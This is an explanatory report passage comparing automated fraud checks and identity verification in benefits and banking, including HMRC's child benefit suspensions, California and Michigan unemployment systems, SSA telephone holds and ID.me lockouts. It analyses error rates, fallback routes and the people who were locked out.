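| Number affected | 22,427 findings | 1.1 million claims | 23,794 claimants |
| Later cleared | 93% | At least 55% | 59% |
| Time to put right | Years | Several weeks | 76% of those cleared by mid-November, 93% by the end of December |
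| Compensation | $20 million settlement | No figure | £3,200, shared by 51 people |

These are shares of the people flagged, not of everyone on the benefit. Britain's 14,156 wrongly suspended claimants were about 0.2 percent of the families receiving child benefit. A check can flag a very small share of people and still be wrong about most of them, as in the earlier calculation with rare fraud.

### Child benefit and the missing return flight

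HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, can pay child benefit for 16 years without hearing from a family, so payments continue if the family emigrates and doesn't report it. HMRC therefore asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to search passenger records for claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The Home Office warned that the records could not prove where anyone lived. Airlines send them before departure, so they include people who never boarded. The search also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned.

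A 2024 pilot went fairly well. The search picked out 4,183 claimants to investigate. HMRC staff first dropped 527 people whose payroll records showed a current job in Britain. They suspended payments to the other 3,656 and eventually found 2,245 of them ineligible, or 54 percent of all those the search picked out.

For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. Experienced staff weren't available, and managers thought the check too difficult for the temporary workers who replaced them. Everyone who had flown to the European Economic Area now received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, which HMRC had not tested. The search also went back five years instead of one, so a parent could lose benefit over an absence that ended before the child was born. HMRC hadn't planned the longer search and noticed it only after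 the rollout had begun.

HMRC stopped child benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry and gave the claimant a month to prove they lived in the UK. About 800 of the claimants lived in Northern Ireland, where a traveller can fly out, return through the Republic of Ireland and cross the land border without appearing in the flight data again. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never left because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

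By the end of October HMRC had stopped opening cases and brought back a simpler payroll check, which cleared 5,327 claimants. HMRC let others confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. It accepted 8,829 claimants in all after an enquiry and judged 9,010 ineligible, and 628 cases were still open in April 2026.

HMRC could have spared up to 5,327 claimants by keeping the payroll check, but 48 percent of the remaining 18,467 were still eligible. Those people lost money because HMRC suspended payments before asking them any questions. When it restarted the checks in March 2026, at 50 new cases a week, it gave claimants a month to reply before stopping payments.

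HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because employees opened the enquiries and suspended the payments. That may be accurate about the final step, but the initial evidence against each claimant was a computer match, and employees no longer checked payroll records before acting on it.

HMRC couldn't calculate how long payments stopped on average. It had opened most of the cases between mid-September and late October, so many eligible claimants probably waited a few weeks, and about 1,000 still had open enquiries at New Year. A family with two children would miss about £45 a week at 2026 rates. HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation as well. Only 51 people, one in 280 of those whose payments were wrongly suspended, received any, and they got an average of £63 each. HMRC cited the low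 total as a sign that claimants had not fared too badly, but it also told the auditors that complaints were a main factor in who got compensation, so the total depends heavily on who complained.

The count of wrongful suspensions changed considerably. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted* gave almost 15,000 legitimate claimants, 1,019 ineligible ones and 7,781 open cases. On those figures, 94 percent of the closed cases were mistakes. But genuine cases closed first, and HMRC had confirmed only a tenth of the ineligible ones by the end of December, so any early error rate was bound to be higher than the final one. In March 2026, HMRC's figures were 13,700 wrongly suspended and 9,600 ineligible. It later reopened some of the ineligible cases after claimants challenged the decision.

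The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a much lower figure, "over 8000". That figure seems to leave out the 5,327 people whom the payroll check cleared, although they had also lost their payments.

Both final figures are uncertain. HMRC ended the benefit of anyone who didn't reply, so the 9,010 probably include some eligible people who never saw the letter or couldn't face dealing with it. HMRC asked for so little evidence by telephone that some of the 8,829 may really have moved abroad. It thinks this limited evidence explains why it found fewer ineligible claimants than in the pilot.

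### Unemployment claims in California and Michigan

California's mass stop was almost fifty times as large. In December 2020 the state's Employment Development Department hired a consultant to screen nearly 10 million pandemic claims for fraud. The consultant flagged 1.1 million, and the department stopped payment on those claims without warning. Claimants then had to pass a new online identity check or lose their claims. About 600,000 passed, but went several weeks without benefits. At the state's average payment of around $330 a week, each week of delay kept roughly $200 million from people who were owed it.

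The department's director, Nancy Farias, later said that it had taken other states' advice and set its fraud filters "on the high end", the Santa Monica Daily Press reported. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought the department could have given people 30 days' notice before stopping their payments. HMRC adopted a similar approach five years later.

An early snapshot shows how little the department knew about the people it had blocked. In February 2021, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*, they stood as follows:

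| Status in February 2021 | People or claims |
|---|---|
| Had verified their identity | 409,000 |
| Had never opened the email asking them to | 454,000 |
| Had given up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Had started but not finished | 10,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |

The groups don't quite add up to 1.1 million, but the confirmed total later rose from 409,000 to 600,000. About 190,000 claims that the department could not yet confirm in February therefore turned out to be legitimate, and it would have been wrong to treat silence as proof of fraud in those cases.

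California blocked more claims by disqualifying them than it did in the mass stop. During the pandemic the department disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, on the grounds that workers had not supplied information it had requested. Almost all of these cases concerned identity documents that the worker had not sent or the department had not processed. Each field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail at the time, and fewer than 1 percent of callers to the state's call centres reached an employee. About 200,000 of the disqualified workers appealed, and the appeals board overturned the decision in 78 percent of cases.

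People with good cases are more likely to appeal, so that rate can't be applied to all 3.4 million. But if a fifth of the 3.4 million were eligible, that would be 680,000 people, more than the mass stop affected. Legislators had asked for weekly figures on workers found ineligible, but the department reported only 705,000 because it didn't count people who had failed on procedural grounds as "found ineligible".

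From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to check whether benefit claimants had lied, rather than who they were. When it found a discrepancy between a claimant's and an employer's records, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no answer came within ten days, it could issue a finding of fraud by itself. The claimant then had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of four times the amount, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed the 22,427 findings the system had made without human involvement and reversed 20,965 of them. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

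That 93 percent is the highest error rate of the three. Two likely reasons are the lack of a reviewer and the penalty for not answering, which California and HMRC also imposed.

### Social Security's telephone checks

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) delayed far more people than it flagged. In early 2025, under pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency, it announced that people who could not prove their identity online would have to visit an office instead of using the telephone, even as it was closing offices. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (Oommen and Sharma, 2026), a study of blind and low-vision users, cites research showing that in 35 states, more than a tenth of older people would have had to travel over 45 miles to the nearest office.

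The Social Security Administration lifted its limits on telephone claims in stages. TheTaxBook's *SSA Gets Rid of its No Phone Policy* dates the first exemptions, for disability insurance, Medicare and Supplemental Security Income, to 26 March and the full reversal to 12 April. The agency announced that people could again make any kind of claim by telephone from 14 April (Social Security Administration, 2025). Software would look for anomalies in their accounts, and anyone it flagged would have to prove their identity in person. The agency expected to flag up to 70,000 of 4.5 million telephone claims a year, according to The Hill's *Social Security walks back cuts to phone services, announces 'anti-fraud check'*.

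To give the software time, staff had to hold claims for up to three business days. Less than a month later Stephen Evangelista, the deputy commissioner for operations, asked to end the hold in a memo the Social Security Administration (2025) has since released. He wrote that the hold had cut field offices' ability to process telephone retirement claims on time by 25 percent, and that none of the flagged cases had so far shown a high probability of fraud.

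Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) gives a slightly different count. The software had flagged fewer than 1 percent of more than 110,000 claims, and two had a high probability of being fraudulent. Government Executive (2025) added that even those two were not certain to be fraudulent. The agency dropped the hold in mid-May but kept the software.

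Two likely frauds in 110,000 claims is a rate of about 0.002 percent. The agency may have missed some fraud, because it had only a few weeks to investigate, and the check may have deterred some criminals. Even so, such a low rate makes a three-day delay for every telephone claimant very hard to justify. The hold caused at most part of the backlog. Pending retirement, survivor and Medicare claims rose from 364,277 in September to 597,022 in April, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people, but the hold covered only the last two weeks of that period, and new claims were at a record high.

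Telephone fraud at the agency mostly involves redirecting payments. A thief who knows enough about a pensioner can call and have the monthly payment sent to another bank account. In public debate, people confused this with fraudulent claims. Fortune (2025) traced the assertion that 40 percent of calls were fraudulent to an agency statement that roughly 40 percent of *direct deposit fraud* involved a telephone call.

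The agency's inspector general has the best estimate of the losses. Investigators identified 3,109 people who reported a missing payment after their bank details were changed through the national telephone line in late 2023. *SSA Beneficiaries Did Not Always Authorize Direct Deposit Changes by Telephone* (SSA OIG, 2025) estimates that thieves redirected $2.2 million in payments from 1,197 of them, or about $1,800 each. The estimate is based on a random sample of 200 cases, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 1,000 to 1,400 victims. It covers a single quarter and includes only thefts that went through that telephone line and that the victim noticed.

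The case for strict checks on changes of bank details is therefore considerably stronger than the case for holding new claims. People do both by phone with the same agency, and a policy against "phone fraud" that doesn't separate them will mostly delay new claims, where delays are harder to justify.

### Frozen cards and applicants with no way in

A claimant can pass the agency's checks and still be unable to get the money from the bank. California paid unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards from Bank of America. In July 2020 the bank gave the state a list of almost 66,000 suspicious accounts. In September the state told the bank to freeze 344,000 cards but had no plan for unfreezing those that belonged to genuine claimants.

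The following January, the California Employment Development Department (2021) replied to the state auditor that the bank had its own duty to prevent fraud and could see transactions that the department could not. The auditor commented that the department did not appear to know the status of all the frozen accounts and had no central system for tracking them. The department therefore could not have worked out what share of the freezes were mistakes. Either institution could block a card, and a cardholder might need both to unblock it.

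In July 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Bank of America $100 million, and another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined it $125 million. They found that the bank had stopped properly investigating cardholders' reports of unauthorised transactions and had used an automated filter instead. The filter checked for a simple set of warning signs, and if a report matched, the bank rejected it and froze the account. Someone who reported that a thief had spent part of their benefits could therefore lose access to the rest.

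The consumer bureau expected Bank of America to pay hundreds of millions of dollars in redress, on top of the fines. Cardholders also sued, and the federal courts brought their cases together in San Diego. The expected redress far exceeds HMRC's £3,200, more because regulators forced the bank to pay than because its customers had suffered more. The regulators ordered the bank to compensate a whole class of customers, whereas HMRC waited for individuals to show a loss.

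Some people are locked out before any check can flag them. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes an automated system that verified applicants for a consumer credit product. It settled about four in five cases on the same day and sent the others to a person. But because the lender required two-factor authentication, the system admitted only applicants with both a working mobile number and a working email address. About one applicant in nine had only one of these, usually because they had lost access to an old email account or couldn't remember the address.

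About 100 of the 900 applicants never entered the system. Of the other 800, the software settled around 640 and people reviewed 160. If the lender measured only the cases that entered, the excluded 100 would not count as errors. The lender considered a separate route for them but abandoned it because its security rules did not allow a single channel, and helping people recover lost credentials would have cost more than the product could support.

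Guda and colleagues call these applicants legitimate, but the system never checked them, so some may have been impostors. The one-in-nine figure comes from a single unnamed institution whose records are confidential, and other lenders may do better or worse. The reasoning about cost seems likely to hold elsewhere, since a lender loses only a prospective customer when it turns someone away.

The same system also made some customers complete an unnecessary verification step. The lender's compliance team had dropped the step for applicants above a certain credit score, but the software kept applying the old policy because a reviewer had not yet approved the new document. Internal auditors discovered the problem. The people monitoring the system had missed it because their alarms were designed to catch fraud and weren't triggered by extra checks.

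### How much fraud was there?

Fraud against California's pandemic programmes was enormous, even allowing for weaknesses in the estimates. Between March and December 2020, the state paid about $10.4 billion on some 597,000 claims that it later judged potentially fraudulent. Around $810 million of suspect payments went to claims in prisoners' names. These claims are the strongest evidence of fraud, because claimants have to be available for work and prisoners are not.

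The auditor also blamed the state for acting late. Federal officials had warned it about fraud in the spring, but it introduced most of its new checks only in October or later, after the money had gone. On that account, the mass stop was partly an attempt to make up for checks that the department should have had in place before it paid anyone. The evidence suggests that the department was too lax in the spring and then too harsh in December.

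Nearly all the fraud losses were in the temporary federal programme for people not covered by regular unemployment insurance. The California Employment Development Department's *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Activities* (2021) lists identified fraud as 24 percent of payments in that programme and 0.74 percent in the regular one.

Even the regular programme's losses are uncertain. The department later suspected $1.3 billion of fraud in state benefits, but it had counted claims as fraudulent when workers did not respond to a request to confirm their identity. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought this figure was too high, because many of those workers had used up their benefits and had little reason to reply, and others may have tried to send documents and given up. It estimated that the fraud might be as little as $100 million, one-thirteenth of the department's figure.

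Estimates of fraud *prevented* are weaker still:

| Estimate for California | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| $7 billion | The department, January 2021 |
| $12.8 billion | The state auditor, the same month |
| Up to $60 billion | The department's report on 2020 |
| $120 billion | The department's director, to legislators |

The first two figures differ only in method. The department valued all the potential fraud at $17.4 billion and subtracted the $10.4 billion it had paid out. The auditor preferred a method that allowed a direct comparison with the amount paid. The department's averages give a similar result. A typical claim lasted 16.1 weeks and paid $282 a week, plus an extra $600 a week for a third of that time, or about $7,800 in total. For the 1.6 million claims the department stopped before payment, that comes to $12.4 billion.

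This arithmetic assumes that all 1.6 million claims were fraudulent and that each would have run for the average time. Neither assumption is safe. The department had identified the claims through its manual identity checks, at a time when it could not open its mail, and the auditor described them only as potentially fraudulent.

The two larger figures need even more caution. The department credited its screening with preventing "up to" $60 billion, and the director told legislators that new identity software and other measures had stopped an estimated $120 billion in attempts, according to CBS News. The second figure exceeds the $113 billion that the regular and temporary programmes together paid out in 2020. Counting attempts can also overstate the losses prevented, because a criminal who files the same stolen identity ten times could collect only once.

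Britain's £60 million figure is more reliable because HMRC investigated the claims one by one. That is about £6,300 for each ineligible claimant, or, at 2026 rates, four and a half years of benefit for one child or nearly three years for two. Most of the saving must therefore be future payments that HMRC assumes it would otherwise have made. The figure depends on how soon these people would have reported their move or HMRC would have found out some other way.

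HMRC had expected £128 million in the first year and promised a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. By the time of the audit, it had not yet counted the cost of repairing the rollout. Ending about 9,000 payments to people who had left the country is still a real gain, but HMRC could have achieved most of it without suspending anyone's payments on the first day.

### When people don't answer

In several of these records, the agency needed an answer from the claimant, and many claimants never gave one. The agency's assumptions about these claimants can affect the final statistics more than the accuracy of its software does.

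During the pandemic, Colorado referred 1,134,126 unemployment claimants to ID.me, a private identity verification company. Only 137,027 had verified their identity when CBS News' *Colorado Unemployment Claimants Struggling With ID.me Verification Stuck With No Income* appeared, and the state believed this was because most claimants were fraudsters. The state also reported that about 14 percent of those who tried to verify online failed and needed a video call. If that rate held throughout, roughly 159,000 people had tried and 22,000 of them had failed. That would leave about 975,000 who had not tried or had not got far enough to be counted.

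Many of them were surely criminals, who would not want to show their faces. ID.me put the fraud rate at over 30 percent for new claims in the federal pandemic programme and "north of 50%" for older, backlogged ones. The state was in effect assuming a rate closer to 88 percent. People who had gone back to work, missed the message or lacked a suitable phone probably account for some of the difference.

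The Social Security Administration reasoned the same way about changes of bank details. Between 29 March and 26 April 2025, its new tools flagged over 20,000 Social Security numbers after callers requesting a change failed a security measure. Up to 72 percent of the people flagged did not resubmit the request. A spokesperson called this "a strong indicator that many attempts may not have been legitimate" and put the savings at $19.9 million. Nextgov/FCW pointed out that real customers might have given up.

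The inspector general's estimate implies about 400 successful thefts a month through the telephone line in late 2023. To save the claimed $19.9 million at $1,800 per theft, the tools would have had to prevent about 11,000 thefts in under two months. Allegations of this kind of fraud had risen since 2023, and thieves make more attempts than they complete, so the two figures could both be right. But it seems more likely that many of the silent callers were pensioners who decided not to change their bank details.

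Complaint figures don't make up for missing records of wrongly stopped payments. In the week of 15 September 2025, HMRC handled 132 calls from claimants affected by the child benefit checks. Six weeks later, it handled 3,205 in a week. By then HMRC had cut off thousands of eligible families, but complaints about child benefit as a whole had not risen, so a manager watching only complaints would have missed the problem. People whose money has stopped call first to get it back and complain formally later, if at all.

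The inspector general's approach to stolen payments would fill the gap better. An agency could draw a random sample of 200 people who never replied, then try to reach them by telephone, by letter and through their employers' records. If 60 of them were genuine, the agency would know that about 30 percent of the cases with no reply were lockouts, give or take 6 percentage points. The check would cost very little compared with the millions such a programme is claimed to save, and it would replace the assumption behind most of those savings with an estimate based on evidence.

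## Case reports, complaints and interviews with people locked out

Agencies rarely find out why people stop replying to them. Some people locked out by agencies and banks have told a journalist, an ombudsman or a researcher what happened. In most of these accounts, a fallback route existed but didn't work for that person. If accurate, such accounts can show how a fallback fails, though not how common lockouts are.

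### Two bank customers blocked over their voices

In 2016, weeks after First Direct introduced its voice check, the system failed to recognise a woman who had banked there for about 30 years. She told MoneySavingExpert that she asked to opt out of voice recognition and the bank promised to call her back. When it did, she refused to give password details because the caller could have been anyone. The bank said her only other option was to visit an HSBC branch, which was inconvenient for her. She went two weeks without access and couldn't pay her bills. The problem ended after she wrote to the chief executive, and the bank credited her £100.

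The account is hers alone, and she gave it anonymously. First Direct confirmed only that its system may sometimes reject a genuine customer, for instance when there is background noise. Her story is still believable because it follows the fallback procedure the bank described. Banks warn customers not to give security details to someone who rings them, so a customer who took that warning seriously had only the branch as a fallback.

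The same procedure worked, though badly, for a customer who was abroad without internet access. According to her spouse, the promised call didn't come, and when someone finally rang, she was on a beach with no records to help her answer the questions. Her payment took more than an hour and several expensive calls.

Drew Dalziel's case is better established because the bank admitted its mistake. In July 2018 Dalziel, a transgender woman, rang Santander to query a charge and gave the correct security information. IBTimes UK's *Transgender woman locked out of Santander account* reports that the representative blocked her account because she "sounded like a man". Santander offered to unblock it if she sent a copy of her ID, but her passport was away being updated with her new name and gender. She borrowed money from relatives for a week, until The Telegraph contacted the bank. Santander apologised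 and said its staff had not followed its process for customers who were transitioning.

A person, not a voice biometric system, compared Dalziel's voice with an idea of how a woman sounds, so handing a case to a human doesn't guarantee a better decision. Software might have rejected her too, because she was having vocal training and her voice would no longer have matched an old voiceprint well.

### Three ombudsman decisions on voice identification

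The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service hears from both the customer and the bank, so its decisions are usually more reliable than press reports. Three of its decisions deal with voice identification: *DRN-5929733* on First Direct, *DRN-3649210* on Monzo (a British app-based bank), and *DRN-6253088* on Halifax.

| | First Direct: Mr N | Monzo: Ms F | Halifax: Mr S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's complaint | The voice check struggles with regional accents, and the bank denied him another way to verify | She never agreed to voice recognition, and the bank wanted a recording even to close her account | The bank wouldn't enrol him in voice identification or say why |
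| Alternative offered | Security questions, then a transfer to a colleague | A video without sound, but only during the ombudsman's investigation | Other security measures |
| Decision | Not upheld (2026) | Upheld (2022) | Not upheld (2026) |

Mr N failed the voice check on a call with poor reception. The adviser tried asking him questions instead, but he doubted they were valid and didn't answer. He then hung up before the adviser could transfer him, and switched banks. The ombudsman concluded that First Direct had been willing to help. That seems right on these facts, because a bank can't verify someone who declines every alternative.

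The ombudsman's reasoning about accents is less convincing. It relies on an explanation from First Direct that the ombudsman found credible but could not share with Mr N. Public systems had an average equal error rate of about 25 percent on accents and dialects in the laboratory tests described earlier, so Mr N's suspicion about his accent was reasonable, but one failed call on a bad line can't confirm it. The ombudsman also calls voice identification secure because nobody can imitate a voice as they might a password, which is hard to accept now that software can clone voices.

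When Ms F opened her Monzo account in 2019, the bank was supposed to collect a selfie video of her saying her name. She sent one without speaking, and Monzo didn't notice that her voice was missing. In about January 2021 she logged in from a different device, and Monzo asked for voice verification. She objected. Monzo then told her that it would compare her voice with recordings of her calls about the dispute, which alarmed her further.

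The ombudsman listened to one of those calls and noted that Monzo had already checked her identity in other ways and that it seemed to accept she was the genuine customer. If the bank could eventually accept a silent video, it could have done so at the start. The ombudsman ordered Monzo to delete the recording, pay her £150 and give her a named contact who would talk her through getting into the account and closing it.

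Ms F still hadn't accessed her money by the provisional decision in July 2022, about 18 months after the lockout began. Part of that delay came from the continuing argument over the recording, since by then she could have used the silent video. The award was modest partly because she had another bank account, and the same mistake would have hurt someone with only one account far more.

Halifax told Mr S in November 2025 that he wasn't eligible for voice identification, though he was never locked out. On the same call, he had asked the bank to record a disability. The ombudsman accepted that the bank did not have to discuss its security systems with him, and made no finding that the two were connected. Without an explanation from the bank, he has no way to find out whether they were.

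All three decisions depended on whether the bank promptly offered another way to verify, not on any measurement of the software's accuracy. A bank whose voice check rejects many genuine customers could therefore win every such case if its advisers always offer an alternative.

### Unemployment claimants who failed ID.me's checks

At the height of the pandemic fraud, more than 20 American states sent unemployment claimants to ID.me. Claimants who failed the selfie check three times had to join a video call with an ID.me "trusted referee". Three claimants' accounts from 2021 show different ways this could go wrong.

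Tim Weaver, a gig worker in Las Vegas, told Vice that ID.me's face check rejected him three times without explanation and then locked him out. He tried the company's support chat at all hours. Nevada's staff sent him back to ID.me. After several weeks he posted an angry tweet, and the company contacted him and verified him some days later. He had gone three weeks without benefits and couldn't pay his bills.

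A facial recognition system failed to match "Lucy", a grocery delivery worker and mother of two in Houston, to her driving licence, and Texas denied her unemployment claim in February. She appealed online and rang the helpline, where she would wait two hours and then be cut off. By March she couldn't afford her rent, according to Human Rights Watch's *Facial Recognition Problems Denying US Workers Unemployment Lifeline*. The organisation says she seemed eligible, but nobody had confirmed it.

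Jonee Armstrong in Florida showed reporters from the television station ABC Action News paperwork proving that she had won an appeal over her benefits, but she couldn't get through ID.me's checks to collect them. She passed the checks after the station took up her case. Weeks later, she still hadn't been paid because the state hadn't unlocked her account.

Blake Hall, the company's chief executive, replied that face matching worked about 99.9 percent of the time and that failures came from how people used it, such as by uploading a selfie that showed half a face. He told Vice he was unaware of any eligible person who had been unable to verify, and that the wait for a video call was under five minutes. He told ABC Action News that more than 95 percent of people passed the face match. Grother, the NIST scientist, responded that 95 percent was "not actually a good number". The station calculated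 that a 5 percent failure rate would affect more than 163,000 of Florida's applicants.

A congressional investigation later obtained ID.me's own records. *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022), from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, reports that 10 to 15 percent of users couldn't verify through the automated route and had to join a video call. That is close to the 10.5 percent of people wrongly refused by the best product in the GSA study, although some of the users ID.me couldn't verify automatically were presumably impostors.

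The figures of 99.9 percent, 95 percent, and 85 to 90 percent who passed without a call could all be accurate, because they probably cover different parts of the process, as the vendors' figures discussed earlier do. Only the 85 to 90 percent figure lets a state estimate how many claimants will need a referee.

The waiting times are harder to defend. In April 2021, around the time Weaver was trying to get through, the average wait for a video call was four hours or more in 14 of 21 states, and nearly ten hours in North Dakota. Hall's figure of five minutes could still have been true when he gave it some weeks later. But that April, ID.me also told the federal tax agency that waits were about two hours. It had stopped offering appointments because they were "hindering efficiency". For someone using a library computer or sharing a phone, a four-hour queue with no appointment is close to having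 no fallback. The company later said it regretted the long waits, according to Federal News Network.

New Jersey's average wait was only six minutes. The committees point out that the state had hired another company to verify people in person, which may well explain part of the difference. Comparing one state can't show how much, because New Jersey may also have sent fewer people to the queue.

Hall also said that the company had found no link between skin colour and failing the face match. He told ABC Action News that his team had reviewed about a thousand randomly selected failed matches. A sample of only failures can't show how often each group fails unless the company also knows how many people in each group tried, and Hall said that it didn't track users' demographics. Vanessa Brito, an advocate who had helped thousands of Floridians, had noticed more problems among Black claimants and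 women over 55. Her observation is also limited, because she mainly met people who were stuck.

### Veterans and the people who help them

Complaints about ID.me from American veterans, which Biometric Update summarised in 2022, often involved someone helping the veteran. Some came from people who held power of attorney or were trying to help a veteran in hospital. A selfie check gives a daughter no obvious way to manage her father's prescriptions, even if both are honest. Other veterans were overseas, and some reported unexplained rejections.

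Veterans can now choose between ID.me, Login.gov and CLEAR to sign in to the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). ID.me can verify them by video or in person at some UPS stores. In *Reforming Unemployment Insurance to Support American Workers and Businesses*, Taylor (2024) told Congress on ID.me's behalf that the company offers online, video and in-person checks and works with 16 federal and 40 state agencies.

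The extra routes are more helpful for people who struggle with the camera than for those who struggle with paperwork. Someone whose ID expired more than 12 months ago needs another primary document, such as a passport, and two secondary ones, including one that shows their address. The VA gives court-appointed guardians a temporary way to sign in if their legal papers are already on file. Other relatives and carers need the veteran to sign in personally. This is a sensible precaution because relatives sometimes steal, but it leaves a family without a guardianship order dependent on a veteran who may be too ill to use a phone.

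### Blocked accounts with no reason given

*Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports the case of Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego. Horn says Bank of America suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 in it. Eighteen months later, he was still trying to get the money back. He says the closure nearly ruined his business, and he is suing to recover the money and win protections for other customers.

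The lawsuit has not established that the bank made a mistake, or that software made the decision. A bank may have lawful grounds for suspicion that it can't explain to the customer. Institute for Justice's *Bank Account Closures* notes that US law requires banks to report suspicious activity and forbids them to tell customers they have done so. The institute, a law firm that campaigns against this surveillance, lists regular cash deposits and transactions just under $10,000 among the things that can look suspicious. Both are normal for many small businesses. An honest owner can't correct a misunderstanding if no one is allowed to tell them what it is. The secrecy protects investigations, but it doesn't explain why a customer should wait 18 months for a decision about the money.

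Sharon Jamison's case is less serious but shows what happens when software also handles the complaint. In summer 2026, Amazon blocked the Ontario woman's account soon after she reordered an air conditioner she had cancelled. Emails mentioned policy violations without specifying them, and she said she could reach only chatbots (Foran, 2026, *She wanted to know why she was banned from Amazon*). After CTV News asked about her case, Amazon restored the account, apologised and gave her a $200 gift card. She thinks the repeat order triggered a fraud system, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

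Jamison has fibromyalgia and relies on deliveries because her energy is limited, so losing her shopping account harmed her more than it would most customers, who could buy an air conditioner elsewhere. A shopping account is not an essential service, but the same endless loop of automated replies about a bank account could lead to missed rent.

### Blind and low-vision people who use government services

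Oommen and Sharma studied how blind and low-vision Americans prove their identity to government services, chiefly Social Security. They collected 1,091 Reddit posts, kept the 219 that they judged relevant, and sorted them into seven themes:

| Theme | Reddit posts |
|---|---|
| Impersonation and fraud | 91 |
| Login and authentication failures | 52 |
| Inaccessible verification | 34 |
| Administrative delays and errors | 22 |
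| Distrust of the system | 13 |
| Problems with screen readers or CAPTCHAs | 4 |
| AI and new threats | 3 |

The posts came from general forums about benefits, disability, money and law, and several of those quoted describe problems a sighted person could have had. The table is therefore a poor guide to what troubles blind users most. Only four posts mention screen readers (software that reads a page aloud), but screen readers were a constant concern in the interviews.

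Oommen and Sharma report 16 interviewees in most of their paper, but their comparison of themes uses 13. They also count login failures for all 13, although two people in their list of participants reported no challenges. The counts are unreliable, but the descriptions of what went wrong are specific enough to be useful.

One woman had to leave the Social Security page to fetch a one-time code from her email. When she returned, she had to enter her details again and was sent a new code, so she kept "going in a loop". Another participant turned off his screen reader to find a signature box, signed without knowing where, and turned the reader back on. A woman who couldn't photograph her ID well enough to pass the automated quality check lost access to her benefit letters, and the software gave her no usable error message. One man got further by holding his phone at elbow height and running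 the picture through AI software to check he had photographed the correct side.

Many participants relied on a sighted person instead, with a considerable loss of privacy. At one Social Security office the check-in kiosk had no braille or raised buttons, so a blind visitor brought a friend to read the screen and said her Social Security number aloud in the waiting room. Others dictated personal details to staff or volunteers they hardly knew, or let a stranger guide them through a live video app. Every helper learns information that only the person being checked is supposed to know. Oommen and Sharma don't measure how often helpers misuse it, but even when the helper is trustworthy, other people in the waiting room can overhear.

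The interviews also suggest that blind people can use some face checks. One man could use Apple's Face ID by himself because sounds and vibrations guided him in positioning the phone, but he needed sighted help with ID.me's face check. Another participant once completed an identity check independently by showing documents to a trained agent over video, although such calls were rarely available. Several participants dealt with Social Security mainly by telephone, and one warned that voice cloning could make phone calls the route most vulnerable to impersonation.

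### People who prefer not to use biometrics

Some people can pass a biometric check but don't want to take it. In *What If My Face Gets Scanned Without Consent*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people aged 50 to 73 in China about paying with a face or fingerprint. Participants liked not having to remember a password, but felt that a payment without one was partly out of their control, and they worried about leaks and spoofing. Some gave out as little biometric data as possible or would use it only on their own phones. Many wanted a small extra step, such as saying something to confirm the payment.

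These interviews are about attitudes. Everyone interviewed had already used mobile payments, so they leave out people who can't use a smartphone at all. Few participants were old enough to have the physical problems that Deng and colleagues found in earlier research. For instance, fingerprint quality is worst in people over 70, and swelling from heart failure can change faces and fingertips.

*Digital Doorways to Public Benefits* (2025), from the Digital Benefits Network, draws on research with 33 people in Massachusetts, Arizona and New York who had recently applied online for health coverage, food assistance or unemployment benefits. Biometric Update reports that participants were split on how comfortable they felt with biometrics, and that one New Yorker feared handing over a picture and ID could lead to identity theft.

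Many people like this are doing what security experts recommend, though institutions tend to regard them as uncooperative. The First Direct customer wouldn't give her details to someone who phoned her. One of the blind interviewees gave false answers to security questions because anyone could find the true ones in an obituary. That is a sensible precaution, but it can lock out a person who forgets the invented answers. A fallback designed only for people who fail the biometric check won't help people who decline to take it.

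### What the cases have in common

Several people had to pass the check they had failed before they could complain about it. When Mr N complained that he couldn't get through First Direct's verification, the bank said it couldn't deal with the complaint because it hadn't verified him. The ombudsman considered the complaint anyway. Ms F couldn't close her Monzo account because the bank required a voice recording first. A bank can record and investigate a complaint without revealing anything, though it has to be careful about discussing an account with a stranger.

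Even when people reached staff, the staff often couldn't help. Santander's complaints team told Dalziel that it was following procedures. Nevada and Florida sent claimants back to ID.me, but ID.me couldn't unlock an account that Florida had frozen. Because the job was split between a state and a contractor, a claimant could go unpaid even if each did its own part correctly.

Many people also never learned what had gone wrong. Withholding the reason is sometimes justified, for example when it would show a thief which data to correct or reveal a report to law enforcement. Neither concern applies to a blurred photograph. If photographs showing only half a face caused as many failures as Hall suggested, telling people about the problem after their first attempt might have kept many of them out of the video queue.

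Publicity seems to work remarkably well in these cases, partly because of how they came to light. People helped by an ordinary helpline have no reason to contact a television station. People who give up, or who don't know how to approach a journalist, don't appear either, and their losses may be worse. Few have the support to go to court over a failed check, as Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, did in India. The cases therefore can't show what share of locked-out people need outside help, or whether the problem is growing.

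They do suggest that people in at least one state were regularly turning to outsiders for help. ABC Action News sent Florida's unemployment agency a weekly spreadsheet of people who were stuck, and had passed on more than 27,000 names by the time it reported on Armstrong. Most of those people had problems other than ID.me, though more than 60 had specifically mentioned it in the previous month.

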